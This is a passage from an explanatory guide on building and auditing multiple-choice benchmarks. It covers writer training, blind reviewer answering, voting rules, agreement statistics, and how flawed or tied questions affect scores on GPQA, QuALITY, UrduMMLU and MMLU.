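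Feedback from other workers widened RoBERTa's gap on the unanimous questions to 9.7 points but narrowed UnifiedQA's to 1.4. The workers also graded less consistently than the experts, with an agreement of 0.33 compared with 0.65.

Requiring written justifications didn't make the questions harder. Nangia and colleagues read 100 justifications and found that about 48% were copies or near-copies of others. Nearly all of these were trivial, such as "Good and deep knowledge is needed to answer this question". The rest were generally much better, and some explained why the distractors were wrong. Requiring justifications is therefore of little use unless someone reads them. Checking for copies would no longer be enough, because a language model can now write a different plausible justification for every question.

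### Harder questions, but were they sounder?

The trial provides much less evidence that training prevents flaws. The expert group's discard rate was slightly higher than the baseline group's, and discard rates are a poor measure of how many questions have equivalent options. For most questions, the team took a majority of three votes, two from people who answered the question and one from its writer. If two options are equally good and all three people choose between them, one option always gets at least two votes, so the question stays in the dataset.

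Agreement is a better clue. In the sample that ten people answered, about 90% of the baseline group's questions had high agreement, compared with 83% of the expert group's. Nangia and colleagues think people made more mistakes because the questions were harder, but they accept that some low-agreement questions may be ambiguous, and the figures are consistent with either explanation.

The training may have encouraged some ambiguity. Graders checked whether each question was unambiguous, but they also rewarded difficulty, creativity and distracting options, which can lead writers to make questions more ambiguous. In samples of 200 questions per group, 15% of the expert group's questions were generic, such as "Which of the following is true?", compared with 3% of the baseline group's. These questions have the same weakness as NBME's pseudogout question, though a passage reduces the problem because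 it can show that the other statements are false.

It is also unclear how much the workers learned. Random assignment made the groups similar at the start, but only the most successful trainees wrote the expert group's final questions, and they may have been better writers all along. An organiser with thousands of applicants doesn't need to know whether selection or teaching made the difference, but it matters to one with only a few volunteers, who has to rely on teaching.

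Training also costs less per question for a large benchmark. After training, each question cost $1.75 in both trained groups, the same as in the baseline group. Training the expert group added about $3,200 in payments to workers, or 32 cents per question if the same writers produced 10,000 questions. The experts also spent about 30 minutes per worker on grading in each round, and including their time raises the expert group's cost from $3.76 to $4.23 per question.

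### Other evidence on training writers

In another trial, reported in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (2021), linguists looked for gaps and biases in the data as it arrived and added new constraints to the task. This made the data more reliably challenging than a baseline without lowering its quality. Adding a chatroom where workers could talk to the linguists had no measurable effect. However, the workers were writing sentences for judging whether one statement follows from another, a task that involves no distractors.

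Medical schools have studied question writers for longer, and several of their studies count flaws directly. *Identification of technical item flaws leads to improvement* reports that the item flaw rate fell from 67% in 2009 to 36% in 2010 and 21% in 2011. *Effectiveness of longitudinal faculty development programs on MCQs items writing skills* (2017) found fewer flaws and more working distractors after repeated workshops. *Effects of a long term faculty development program* (Ayub, Kiran and colleagues, 2025) reports fewer flaws after a long course with practice, prompt feedback and peer review.

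Such studies usually compare exams from before and after the training, so something else may have caused the improvement. *Faculty development programs improve the quality of Multiple Choice Questions items' writing* (2015) found that questions in three courses separated strong from weak students better in the year after a workshop, but the students in the two years may have differed. *Barriers and facilitators to writing quality items for medical school assessments* (2019), a review, finds studies over several years more convincing than studies of a single workshop. It describes one such study at King Saud University, in which question quality kept improving from 2012 to 2015, but notes that the study didn't consider staff turnover.

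*Efficacy of Faculty Development Training Workshops (FDTWs) on Writing High-Quality Multiple-Choice Questions* (2024) concludes that one-day workshops can't train people to write good questions without further sessions. However, the main evidence in the abstract is participants' opinions, and 83% of participants believed the workshop could reduce errors.

*Exploring the experiences of content experts with item vetting* (2024) supports an earlier explanation that many errors come from novice writers who know the guidelines but don't apply them. That is a good reason to have writers practise on their own questions. In *The Effect of a One-Day Workshop* (2023), for example, each participant at a medical college in India supplied five questions for the group to discuss and revise.

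These results are more encouraging than those of the earlier review that found no sustained improvement from efforts to enforce item-writing guidelines. Both findings could be right if training works only while it continues. Continuing it is easier for a medical school, which can train the same teachers every year, than for a benchmark whose crowdworkers may write questions for only one afternoon.

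### How Global PIQA worked with its contributors

Global PIQA's organisers couldn't hire only the best fifth of applicants, because for some languages they had only one group of volunteers. According to the 2026 revision of *Global PIQA*, 146 groups contributed to the part of the benchmark written directly in each language, and 128 of them drafted every item by hand. Another 16 groups started from drafts by language models. Two of these reported keeping 14.6% and 22% of their drafts.

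The organisers wanted questions that an average native speaker could probably answer, so writers knew whose judgement counted. The instructions called for similar options with only one clearly correct, and MRL's public call made this more concrete by asking for options that differ in only one or two words. One sample item asks what to do after staining wood, and the options are to let it sit for "several hours" or "several months" so that the stain can dry.

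Those options look almost the same, but one waiting time is hundreds of times longer than the other. Similar wording removes clues such as length and makes it clear to a reviewer exactly what to check. Options cause problems when they are similar in merit, which the branch and the lead pipe in the walking-stick question are not. "Overnight" would be a bad distractor in the waiting-time question because it is also good advice.

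Contributors had a lot of freedom, and some added their own checks for ambiguity. A Telugu group discarded edge cases and ambiguous situations, and an Indonesian group filtered ambiguous solutions out of its model-written drafts. Groups probably differed in how strictly they judged ambiguity.

Contributors could submit their first examples for feedback well before the deadline. The organisers held question-and-answer meetings a month beforehand and kept a set of instruction slides up to date. When a finished dataset fell short, they worked with its authors to improve it. They rejected datasets mainly when the authors didn't reply or wouldn't make the required changes.

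The organisers couldn't read most of the languages, so they first machine-translated about 20 random items per dataset to look for serious problems. They later translated everything into English and spot-checked the answer labels of easy items. They found two datasets in which the labels were often the wrong way round, and the authors corrected and rechecked them.

Spot checks are good at finding this kind of systematic mistake. A sample of 20 items will almost certainly include some wrong labels if half the labels in the dataset are wrong, but it will include none about two-thirds of the time if only 2% are wrong (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). A reader of machine translations will also struggle to judge questions about local customs, and the organisers favoured such questions when choosing the final 100 for each language.

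Native speakers then checked the final items in 126 of the 136 language varieties and changed 7.3% of the items in the original language. The Malayalam writers also identified 22 nonsensical items, which had to be replaced entirely. The 7.3% includes typos, bad grammar and wrong labels, so the share with faulty answers must be lower, but the paper doesn't report it separately. The reviewers came from the contributing teams and were correcting English translations at the same time. Some may have reread their own questions with the same meaning in mind as when they wrote them.

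One check on the translations could also catch equivalent options. The organisers had Gemini 3.0 Flash flag pairs of options whose English versions had no noticeable difference in meaning. About 2% of items failed and went back to native speakers, who could tell whether the problem was in the translation or the original.

Some groups also had people answer the questions without seeing the key. Fifteen people working in 12 language varieties matched the key 95.1% of the time on average, and the organisers updated items after disagreements. The organisers acknowledge that groups that ran such tests may have written better questions to begin with.

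In Global PIQA, later checks found faults that earlier checks, including some by native speakers, had missed. The number of flaws that the early feedback prevented is unknown, because there was no comparison group of contributors who wrote without access to it. The organisers could have measured this by offering feedback to a random half of the groups and having outsiders count the flaws in both halves' questions. The contributors' motives may also have affected the number of flaws, since most were researchers who would become co-authors of the paper.

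### How 109 drafts became 103 items

The translated part of Global PIQA began as 109 four-option questions in English. Two native English speakers wrote them and avoided references to local customs. They took some ideas from questions in the other part that leading models had answered incorrectly, but used only those with unambiguously correct answers. Selecting questions that models get wrong also tends to select flawed ones, and this requirement helps to offset that.

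Two native English speakers reviewed the questions, and Gemini models then translated them into 131 language varieties. The organisers had the stem and each option translated separately because Gemini sometimes "corrected" a wrong option when it translated them together, which would have created a second right answer. Native speakers then fixed the translations and checked that the key was still correct and the other options still wrong.

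The organisers dropped six questions from every language because they were ambiguous, some in English and others only in translation. One of the six involved the difference between melting and dissolving sugar. Suppose it had asked what happens to sugar when it is stirred into tea, with "it dissolves" as the key and "it melts" as a distractor. In careful English only "it dissolves" is right, because the sugar mixes into the tea rather than being turned into a liquid by heat alone. But at least 25 of the 131 language varieties use the same verb for both, so in those varieties a faithful translation would make the two options identical.

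Dropping the question everywhere kept the test the same across languages, which was the purpose of this part of the benchmark. The one exception was Ekpeye, a language of Nigeria that has no terms for north, south, east and west. The organisers removed two questions about directions from the Ekpeye version alone, so it has 101 questions instead of 103.

Translation also gave each English question far more readers than most benchmark questions get. If each reader has a 2% chance of noticing an ambiguity, independently of the others, the chance that at least one notices it is about 4% with two readers and about 93% with 131. Translators must also decide what every word means before they can translate it. A team working in one language could get some of the same benefit by asking several reviewers to restate each question and its options in their own words.

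## Independent answering by reviewers

A reviewer who restates a question shows how they read it. If the reviewer also answers it, the organiser can see whether that reading leads to the keyed answer.

### Why reviewers shouldn't see the key

*Blind answering* means that a reviewer answers an item without seeing the key. Take this item, with A as the key:

Which of these instruments is a woodwind?

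- A. Flute
- B. Saxophone
- C. Trumpet
- D. Violin

Musicians class the saxophone as a woodwind because a vibrating reed produces its sound, but the question's writer assumed it was a brass instrument because its body is brass. A reviewer who can see the key only has to confirm that a flute is a woodwind, and may approve the item within seconds. A blind reviewer has to compare the options to find the answer, and anyone who has played in a wind band will hesitate between A and B.

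Reviewers should answer each question without seeing the key. A reviewer who has seen it already has one answer in mind, like the question's writer or the annotators who had to defend CommonsenseQA's keys. Reviewers should also answer separately, because someone who knows a colleague's answer may look for reasons to accept it.

Reviewers who answer without seeing the key can still miss a second correct answer. Suppose a question asks which instrument is a woodwind, and the options include both the flute, which is the keyed answer, and the saxophone. Many reviewers will pick the flute because it is the more typical woodwind, without considering the saxophone. Their answers match the key, so the organiser doesn't learn of the flaw. How many such items get through depends on how many reviewers answer each question and how many must match the key.

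### What a vote can catch

Suppose that reviewers choose the key of a sound item 90% of the time, and that they split evenly between the two good options of a tied item. If they answer independently, the chance that an item passes is

P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m to n

where n is the number of reviewers, m is the number who must match the key, q is the chance that one reviewer does so, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k reviewers from n.

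| Reviewers who must match the key | Sound items rejected | Tied items passed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 19% | 25% |
| At least 2 of 3 | 3% | 50% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 1% | 50% |
| At least 4 of 7 | 0.3% | 50% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 8% | 19% |
| 5 of 5 | 41% | 3% |

With any odd number of reviewers, a simple majority vote passes half of the items that have two equally good options, because the distractor is as likely to win as the key. Requiring all five reviewers to match the key passes only about 3% of these ties (0.5⁵), but if each reviewer answers sound items correctly 90% of the time, it also rejects 41% of sound items (1 − 0.9⁵). If 50 of 1,000 drafts are ties, unanimity removes about 48 of them and 389 sound items, or about eight sound items for every tie.

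Two equally correct options are harder to catch when most reviewers choose the one marked as the key. If 70% of reviewers choose the flute, the woodwind item will pass 84% of the time when a majority of five must choose the key, and 17% of the time even when all five must. Subjective questions also pass when most reviewers share the writer's taste, though that doesn't make the key correct. If four cooks in five prefer copper saucepans, a majority of five will approve copper as the key 94% of the time.

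Voting is much better at catching wrong answer keys. If 90% of reviewers know the right answer and the rest choose evenly among the other three options, a majority of five will approve only about one in 3,000 wrong keys.

Every voting rule can fail to detect an ambiguous distractor. Suppose one reader in ten interprets the stem in a way that makes a distractor correct, and everyone else chooses the key. The votes will look just like those on a sound item that one reader in ten gets wrong. Adding reviewers would give a more precise estimate of the share who choose the key, but it wouldn't show whether the others made a mistake or found a flaw.

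### Asking about the other options

After each reviewer chooses an answer, and before they see the answer key, the organiser can ask them, "Could another option be defended as equally good, and if so, why?"

Suppose that each of five reviewers has a 40% chance of noticing a tie and a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a sound item, whichever option they chose. The organiser passes an item if a majority matches the key and no more than one reviewer objects. This rule passes about 17% of ties and rejects about 3% of sound items. Requiring four of the five answers to match the key does worse on both counts, passing 19% of ties and rejecting 8% of sound items. Adding two more reviewers without asking the extra question would leave half of the ties in place.

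The real advantage is greater because an objection comes with a reason. If the organiser looks into every objection, only about 4% of ties will go undetected. Reviewers will also raise at least one objection to 23% of the sound items, but the organiser can dismiss a poor objection and keep the item. An objection such as "Saxophones have reeds" takes a minute to check and shows the writer which option to replace. A bare vote for B could come from someone who knows more or less than the writer.

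The question put to reviewers has to include the words "equally good", because a determined reviewer can find an argument for almost any option, and the distractors in a one-best-answer item are allowed some merit. Palta and colleagues had people rate the options one at a time, which gives similar information but takes several judgements per item.

### Measuring agreement

Teams often report how well their reviewers agreed as a single coefficient. Simple percentages can mislead, because reviewers who guess will sometimes agree. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this when two reviewers sort the same items:

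kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

As in the crowdsourcing trial, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each reviewer uses each category.

*Healthy LLMs?* provides a worked value. Two experts sorted 150 early draft questions into a valid category and four kinds of fault, and they agreed on 81%. Their kappa was only 0.39, which implies a chance agreement of about 69%:

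(0.81 − 0.69) ÷ (1 − 0.69) ≈ 0.39

Chance agreement is high when most questions belong in one category. Two people who each mark a random 80% of questions as valid will agree on about 68% of them (0.8² + 0.2²).

When faults are rare, kappa can be very low even if reviewers mostly agree. If two reviewers each flag 5 questions out of 100 and none of their choices overlap, they agree on 90 questions but their kappa is about −0.05. The low value is a useful warning that none of the ten flagged questions has been confirmed by a second reviewer. *Krippendorff's alpha* has the same scale and the same difficulty with rare categories, but it also works with more than two reviewers and with missing answers.

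Average agreement between reviewers can be high even when many questions are flawed. If every reviewer chooses the key on 90 of 100 four-option questions, and reviewers split evenly between two options on the other 10, any two reviewers will agree 95% of the time on average. With chance agreement at 25%, the agreement coefficient is 0.93, which most readers would call excellent even though a tenth of the questions are broken. The coefficient describes the reviewers and their instructions, so the organiser needs the answers to each question to decide which ones to keep.

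### How GPQA used experts and non-experts

GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, relies heavily on blind answering. It consists of four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written so that people from other fields can't answer them even with a search engine. One of its makers describes the procedure and its weaknesses in a post on a site run by NYU.

An expert wrote each question in about half an hour. A second expert in the field answered it and commented on it, and the writer could then revise it. Another expert answered the revised version, and three non-experts also tried. The non-experts could earn large bonuses for correct answers and spent more than 35 minutes per question on average. Experts earned almost $100 an hour, and the whole project cost about $120,000, not counting the salary of the post's author.

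GPQA's expert reviewers tested whether the key was right, while its non-expert reviewers tested whether the question was hard. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the non-experts answered only 34% of the 448 questions in GPQA's main set correctly, despite unrestricted web access. Non-experts would also be marked wrong on a question with a wrong key, but the experts' answers should expose the error. Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, didn't have to verify a solution if checking it would take more than five minutes.

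The experts matched the key 65% of the time on the unfiltered collection. The team read all of their comments and found that in 25% of the disagreements, the expert acknowledged or described a mistake of their own. Crediting those answers raises agreement by about 9 percentage points (0.25 × 35%), to 74%.

The share of flawed questions could exceed the remaining 26%, which the post treats as the maximum, because experts sometimes agree with the key of a flawed question. If two options are equally correct, experts would match the key half the time, so ties in 52% of the collection could alone produce a 26% disagreement rate. The real share is surely far lower, because the questions are difficult and, as the post notes, even experts in the same subfield know different things.

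### The Diamond subset

Most people who test models on GPQA use a subset of 198 questions called Diamond. It includes a question only if both experts matched the answer key, or if one did and the other had made a clear, demonstrable mistake. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, most of the non-experts also had to answer the question incorrectly. Diamond leaves out 250 of the 448 questions in the main set, or 56%, but this is not an error rate, because many of those questions may have been sound but too easy, or too hard for one of the experts.

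If two experts are each equally likely to choose either option on a tied question, both will match the key 25% of the time. The exception for mistakes could let more tied questions pass. Exactly one expert matches the key half the time, and if the other conceded at the overall rate of 25%, the pass rate would rise to 37.5% (25% + 0.25 × 50%). The actual rate should be lower, because choosing one of two good options isn't a demonstrable mistake. But experts made these concessions after learning the intended answer, and someone who has just been marked wrong may accept it too readily.

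The post describes a physics question about Kraus operators, which represent how noise changes a quantum state, that shows the risk. The first expert admitted to "a careless mistake" and liked the question a lot. The second pointed out that the question wrongly attributed the operators to a state instead of to the process acting on it. The team allowed only one revision, after the first expert's answer, so the error stayed. The post also reports a faulty formula in the question, which neither expert mentions in the quoted comments.

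A physicist later told the post's author that the keyed answer was still recognisably correct, so the mistakes needn't have made anyone get the question wrong. A second revision would have fixed the wording, but the team would then have needed another expert to answer the new version.

Nobody can judge Diamond's accuracy from the experts' original answers, because the team used those answers to choose the questions. The post offers a guess, unsupported by measurement, that experts seldom choose the keyed answer for the wrong reasons. It suggests measuring how often they do by having writers and experts discuss each question together.

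### Later examinations of GPQA

Model scores now provide some evidence about Diamond's answer keys. Vals AI's leaderboard *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists a top score of 95.45% as of 1 September, or 189 of the 198 questions. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on the benchmark because scores are close to the maximum. If 26% of Diamond (about 51 questions) had indefensible keys, the top model would have matched at least 42 of those keys. That is hard to believe unless the model had learned the answers or become very good at predicting question writers' mistakes, a skill that stronger models will probably acquire, according to the post.

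Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for questions on which stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to match the key. They applied the method to seven benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. Judging GPQA's keys takes specialists, so Land and Bikel assumed all the keys were correct when they measured how well the method worked. Their results therefore don't show how many of Diamond's keys are wrong.

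A separate audit covered GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MMMU-Pro, which includes images. According to an unsigned summary in Daily News, *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken*, up to 12% of questions were broken because of formatting errors, wrong answer keys or multiple valid answers. The summary also reports that the researcher released cleaned datasets and a ledger with a reason for every rejected question. It does not name the researcher, identify any rejected question or give a separate rate for each benchmark.

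Parts of the summary are doubtful. It presents the audit as explaining why top models seemed stuck at 92–93% on Diamond, but Vals AI lists three models at 94.7% or higher. If 12% of Diamond (about 24 questions) were broken, the top model would have matched the key on at least 15 of them. That is plausible if the faults were mostly ties or bad formatting, but unlikely if they were mostly wrong keys.

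According to the summary, top models scored about 98% on the cleaned versions. These scores don't confirm the audit, because deleting questions that models miss raises their scores whether or not the questions are flawed. A model that gets 93 of 100 questions right will score about 98% if someone deletes five of the seven it missed. The relevant evidence is the reason given for each rejection, which specialists would need to check. Until they do, 12% is an unconfirmed upper figure for three benchmarks and is weak evidence about Diamond.

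### Three other ways to combine answers and ratings

GPQA's experts could raise problems in their comments, but the rule for Diamond counted only answers and admitted mistakes. Other teams have given reviewers a formal way to object. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) is a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Joshua Harris and colleagues at the UK Health Security Agency reviewed part of a public-health benchmark for *Healthy LLMs?*. *URDUMMLU* (Tabassum, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) consists of Urdu questions from Pakistani exams and websites, and its reviewers supplied answers for the exam questions.

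| | QuALITY | Public-health benchmark | UrduMMLU exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the questions | Hired writers | A language model | Examiners |
| Questions reviewed | 7,620 | 800 | 17,565 |
| Reviewers per question | 3 or 5 without a time limit, 5 with one | 2 for 150 questions, 1 for 650 | 2 |
| Could reviewers see a key? | No | Yes | No key existed |
| Rejected or judged faulty | 11.6% | 5.5% | 17.7% |

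The bottom row isn't a ranking of the three benchmarks by quality. QuALITY's figure includes questions for which reviewers couldn't settle on an answer, and UrduMMLU's includes text that software garbled when extracting it from scanned exams. A stricter rule also rejects more questions from the same set.

### Telling hard questions from flawed ones

QuALITY separates difficulty from ambiguity by having people answer under two conditions. In the timed condition, five people saw the question and options first, then had 40 seconds to search the passage and 5 more seconds to answer. In the untimed condition, people read the whole passage and answered at their own pace. People who skim should get a sound but difficult question wrong and people who read the whole passage should get it right, while both groups should have trouble with a flawed question.

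After each untimed answer, reviewers said whether one option was the most correct, whether "two or more answer choices are equally correct", or whether the question was unclear or unrelated to the passage. They also named the best distractor, and the team passed this feedback on to the writers. Writers earned a $1.20 bonus for each question that most timed readers got wrong, if most untimed readers chose the writer's answer and rated the question unambiguous. This incentive is much safer than paying for every question a model gets wrong.

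Pang and colleagues also tested whether their reviewers could recognise a flaw. The qualification task contained ten questions, two of them deliberately ambiguous, and applicants had to spot at least one of the two. Of 148 applicants, 45 passed the whole task. The team later discovered that a third question was ambiguous by accident.

The team kept 6,737 questions, each of which had an answer with more than half the votes, counting the writer's own, and was rated answerable and unambiguous by a majority of reviewers. The vote overruled the writer's answer on about 4% of all the questions reviewed. Voting is a good way to correct wrong keys but a poor way to find questions with two equally good options. If each of five reviewers is equally likely to pick either option, such a question still gets a majority answer about 69% of the time, including 19% of the time when the majority picks the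 writer's distractor.

Reviewers therefore had to catch ties mainly through the ambiguity rating, which required most of them to object. If each of five reviewers has a 40% chance of noticing a tie, three or more will notice it only 32% of the time. The payments may have lowered that figure. Reviewers earned $0.50 per question if both their answer and their ambiguity rating agreed with the majority. Since individual reviewers rated well over 90% of questions unambiguous, a reviewer who spotted a subtle problem would usually lose money by reporting it.

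Reviewers agreed well by the usual measures. The median alpha for their answers was 0.71, and 92.6% of individual ambiguity ratings matched the majority. Pang and colleagues didn't rely on alpha for the ambiguity ratings because so few were negative.

A later check suggests that some problems remained. Three new people answered each of 367 questions from the finished benchmark. Their majority answer matched the key on 93.5% of the questions (97.0% of the easier ones and 89.1% of those that most timed readers had missed), yet they rated 98.5% of the questions answerable and unambiguous. People who disagree with the key evidently seldom suspect the question. Some had misread a long story, but others may have found a defensible second answer without realising that the key was defensible too.

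### Where reviewers draw the line

The public-health reviewers had trouble telling faulty questions from sound ones. A language model had written the questions from UK government guidance, each with an intended answer and six distractors, which it was told to make "very plausible and challenging". The team then reviewed a random sample of 800 of the 8,090 finished questions to estimate how many were faulty.

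Pairs of experts first reviewed 150 questions, and the whole group settled any differences. This was meant to align the reviewers' standards before they reviewed the other 650 alone. They found about 5.5% of the 800 questions invalid (95% confidence interval: 4.1% to 7.3%). In most of the invalid questions, a distractor was arguably as good as the key.

Harris and colleagues say that the line between a challenging distractor and an equally valid answer is subjective. Their written criteria may have made it harder to draw. A question was invalid if a distractor was clearly more accurate than the key, and acceptable if every distractor was worse. The criteria don't directly cover distractors that are as good as the key, which turned out to be the most common fault, so reviewers had to decide for themselves whether those questions counted as ambiguous.

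The confidence interval covers only the sampling error from choosing 800 questions, not differences between reviewers, which could matter more. In a separate set of early drafts, two experts using written categories differed on nearly a fifth of questions, with a kappa of 0.39. Those drafts had more faults, so the kappa doesn't measure agreement in the final review. Most of the final sample had only one reviewer, so a stricter or more lenient group could have reported a noticeably different rate.

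The reviewers also judged the questions with the marked answer in view. Five other people answered 600 of the questions blind, using search engines, and got 88% right. But they weren't public-health specialists and aimed to spend no more than two minutes per question. The team used this score as a human baseline for models. It could also have used the wrong answers to choose questions to recheck, especially where people gave good reasons for picking the same distractor.

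### Edit the item or flag it

UrduMMLU's reviewers could accept, reject, edit or flag a question. They were to edit it if changing the text would repair it, and flag it if the problem needed someone else's decision. Typos, missing spaces, repeated words and wrong subject labels called for an edit. Reviewers flagged a question if it had several correct options or none, was ambiguous, referred to a missing picture or fell outside the benchmark's scope. They were not to change a question's meaning or turn a wrong option into a right one.

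Reviewers could also press an "unsure" button if a minute of searching couldn't settle a question, or if its options still looked equally plausible after a search. This gave reviewers who noticed a tie an alternative to guessing, which GPQA's and QuALITY's answer forms did not offer.

The team kept a question only if both reviewers chose the same answer and neither flagged it or marked it unsure. Of the 17,565 exam questions, they kept 14,459. They dropped 1,611 because the reviewers chose different answers, 1,247 because a reviewer flagged them, 243 because a reviewer was unsure and 5 because only one reviewer had answered.

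The exams came without answer keys, so the answer the reviewers agreed on became the key. Two reviewers are therefore less likely to catch a question with two equally good options than they were for GPQA. If each reviewer picks between those options at random, they agree half the time, but both match a writer's key only a quarter of the time. If both reviewers share a misconception, their wrong answer also becomes the key. Reviewers could look facts up online, with a target of 15 to 30 seconds per question, so two people could easily have copied the same mistake from the same page.

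Tabassum and colleagues report 90% agreement, or 0.87 after correcting for an assumed 25% agreement by chance. Both figures exclude the flagged and unsure questions, which is reasonable if the aim is to describe how consistently people answered. Counting those questions as disagreements would lower the corrected figure to about 0.76.

The team later compared identical or nearly identical questions in the combined collection, which included more than 14,000 questions from websites, and discarded 820 groups with conflicting answers. Some of these conflicts may be legitimate, since changing "largest" to "smallest" changes the answer but hardly changes the wording. Others must be errors that had passed the earlier checks. This comparison requires no additional reviewers, but it works only on questions that have a near-duplicate.

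Editing can also introduce errors. When two reviewers corrected the same text differently, the team automatically used the longer version, and the published rules don't require anyone to answer the corrected question again. That hardly matters for a repeated word, but in one physics question the extraction software had lost the superscripts, which made every option wrong. If software turns 10² into 102 and a reviewer restores the wrong exponent, the question will look correct, and only someone who works it out again will notice the error.

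## What flawed questions do to scores, and how answer patterns reveal them

Some flawed questions get past every reviewer and count towards the published score. If the flaw is that two or more options are equally good, its effect on the score is easy to calculate. Such ties also produce patterns in models' answers that can help a benchmark's builders find them.

### Why a perfect model might score 95%

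Suppose that a share d of a benchmark's items have k equally good options each, and that models choose evenly among them. If a model gets a share a of the sound items right, its observed accuracy will be about

A = (1 − d) × a + d ÷ k

If 10% of the items are two-way ties, a perfect model would get all the sound items and half the ties right, for a score of 90% + 5% = 95%. With three-way ties, it would score about 93%.

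The formula works best for strong models because it assumes that a model always rules out the bad options in a tied item. A model that guesses at random on four-option items scores 25% with or without ties, but the formula gives 27.5%.

Ties also bring scores closer together. If model X gets 96% of the sound items right and model Y gets 95%, their expected scores are 91.4% and 90.5%. The gap shrinks in proportion to the share of sound items, from 1 point to 0.9. This small change matters less than luck on the ties.

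On a benchmark with 1,000 items, 100 of them ties, suppose X gets 9 more of the sound items right than Y. Each model matches the key on about 50 ties, but the difference between their counts has a standard deviation of about 7 items (√(2 × 100 × ¼) ≈ 7.1), so Y finishes ahead about 9% of the time. This is more likely on a shorter benchmark. With 200 items, 20 of them ties, X might get 173 sound items right and Y 171, and Y would finish ahead about 21% of the time.

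When a question has two good options and the writer chose arbitrarily which one to make the key, a model gains or loses the point by luck. Running the test again may not correct for this, because the model may give the same answer every time.

### Close scores near the top

Ties account for most of a strong model's misses. On the 1,000-item benchmark, a model that gets 60% of the sound items right misses 360 of them and about 50 ties, so ties make up 12% of its misses. A model that gets 99% of the sound items right misses 9 of them and about 50 ties, so ties make up 85%. Leads are also smaller among top-scoring models. Luck on the 100 ties will practically never erase a 10-point lead, but it can easily erase a lead of half a point.

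*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes a multiple-choice test that has reached this stage. A model sees a word in a sentence and picks its meaning from a dictionary's list. After experts changed 211 answers and removed 56 unanswerable items, the best model scored 95.6%, and the top three model families were statistically indistinguishable. On the hardest items, three lexicographers agreed only moderately (kappa 0.54), partly because the dictionary splits some meanings so finely that two fit the same sentence. Merging close meanings raised the experts' agreement and the models' accuracy.

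Correcting a benchmark can also change how models rank. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* reports that about 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, are invalid, and that revising them moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that flawed evaluations can also misrepresent safety cases.

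Rankings don't always change much, though. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of pictures that models had failed on. Accepting corrected labels as well as the original ones raised the best model's accuracy by 10.5 percentage points on a sample of 598 images. But the rankings before and after had a Kendall's tau of 0.90, which means about 95% of pairs of models kept their order. Most of the models had presumably lost points on the same images.

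### When models share a preference

Models may not split evenly on a tie. If q is the chance that a model picks the keyed option on a tied item, then

A = (1 − d) × a + d × q

When 10% of the questions are ties, a perfect model scores 98% if it picks the writers' preferred option on 80% of them, but only 92% if it does so on 20%. In the first case, the ties barely affect the score. If all models choose the same options on the ties, every score rises or falls by the same amount and the ranking doesn't change.

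Ties distort the ranking most when some models are better than others at predicting which option the writers marked correct. If X picks the key on 50% of ties and Y on 80%, Y gains 3 percentage points, more than enough to overtake X in the earlier example. Adding more questions would reduce the effect of luck but not this advantage.

Models tend to agree even when they are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on the HELM suite, two models that both missed a question gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choices among three distractors would match a third of the time. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often, so stronger models may increasingly choose the same option when two are equally good.

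A model can also match faulty answer keys because it has learned them. Land and Bikel found that one model trained to rate answer quality agreed with 78% of the keys their method had flagged as wrong in human-preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. Benchmark questions may have been in its training data, or its makers may have tuned it too closely to such tests, but we can't tell which from its answers alone.

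### The faults in MMLU

Most of MMLU's questions come from exams, textbooks and quizzes that students found online. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects to create MMLU-Redux. The experts first checked whether the question and options were clear, then how many options were correct, and finally whether the answer key was right. The overall rates in the table account for each subject's size.

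| Fault | All of MMLU (estimate) | Virology, of 100 | Professional law, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.5% | 14 | 4 |
| Unclear options | 0.4% | 2 | 1 |
| No correct answer | 0.6% | 4 | 0 |
| Several correct answers | 1.5% | 4 | 11 |
| Wrong key | 1.4% | 33 | 2 |
| Any fault | 6.5% | 57 | 18 |

If the items with several correct answers have exactly two each, a perfect model loses about 0.8 percentage points on them. It loses up to 2 more on items with wrong keys or no correct answer. That leaves a ceiling of about 97%, before counting the unclear questions.

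The 1.5% estimate is imprecise. Professional law is MMLU's largest subject, with 1,534 of its 14,042 questions, and accounts for nearly four-fifths of the estimated items with several correct answers. The overall rate therefore depends mainly on 11 such items in a sample of 100 law questions, and a sample that small could easily put the law figure off by 6 percentage points in either direction. One likely cause of the multiple correct answers is that many law questions are based on US law but don't specify it, so a distractor may be correct elsewhere.

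Formal logic had 13 faulty items, nine of which had several correct answers. Gema and colleagues cite a logic question where "(F and L) and not C" is marked correct in the answer key but "F and L and not C" is marked wrong, although the brackets don't change the meaning.

Deciding which options are correct can be difficult even for people looking for errors. Gema and colleagues' example of a question with more than one correct option is about which country lies in both Europe and Asia, and they list Russia and Turkey as correct. Kazakhstan is also an option, and by the usual boundary its western end is in Europe, which would make it correct too.

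Most of the virology faults were wrong answer keys, probably introduced when someone copied questions from a textbook's quizzes. One question asks for the "current best option" for preventing future outbreaks of Ebola, and the answer marked correct in MMLU is to send in European and American army teams. The other options are rebuilding health services, early diagnosis and developing vaccines. Correcting the key would make it match the textbook, but "best" would still be subjective, and "current" would still be out of date because regulators approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019.

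### What correction did to the rankings

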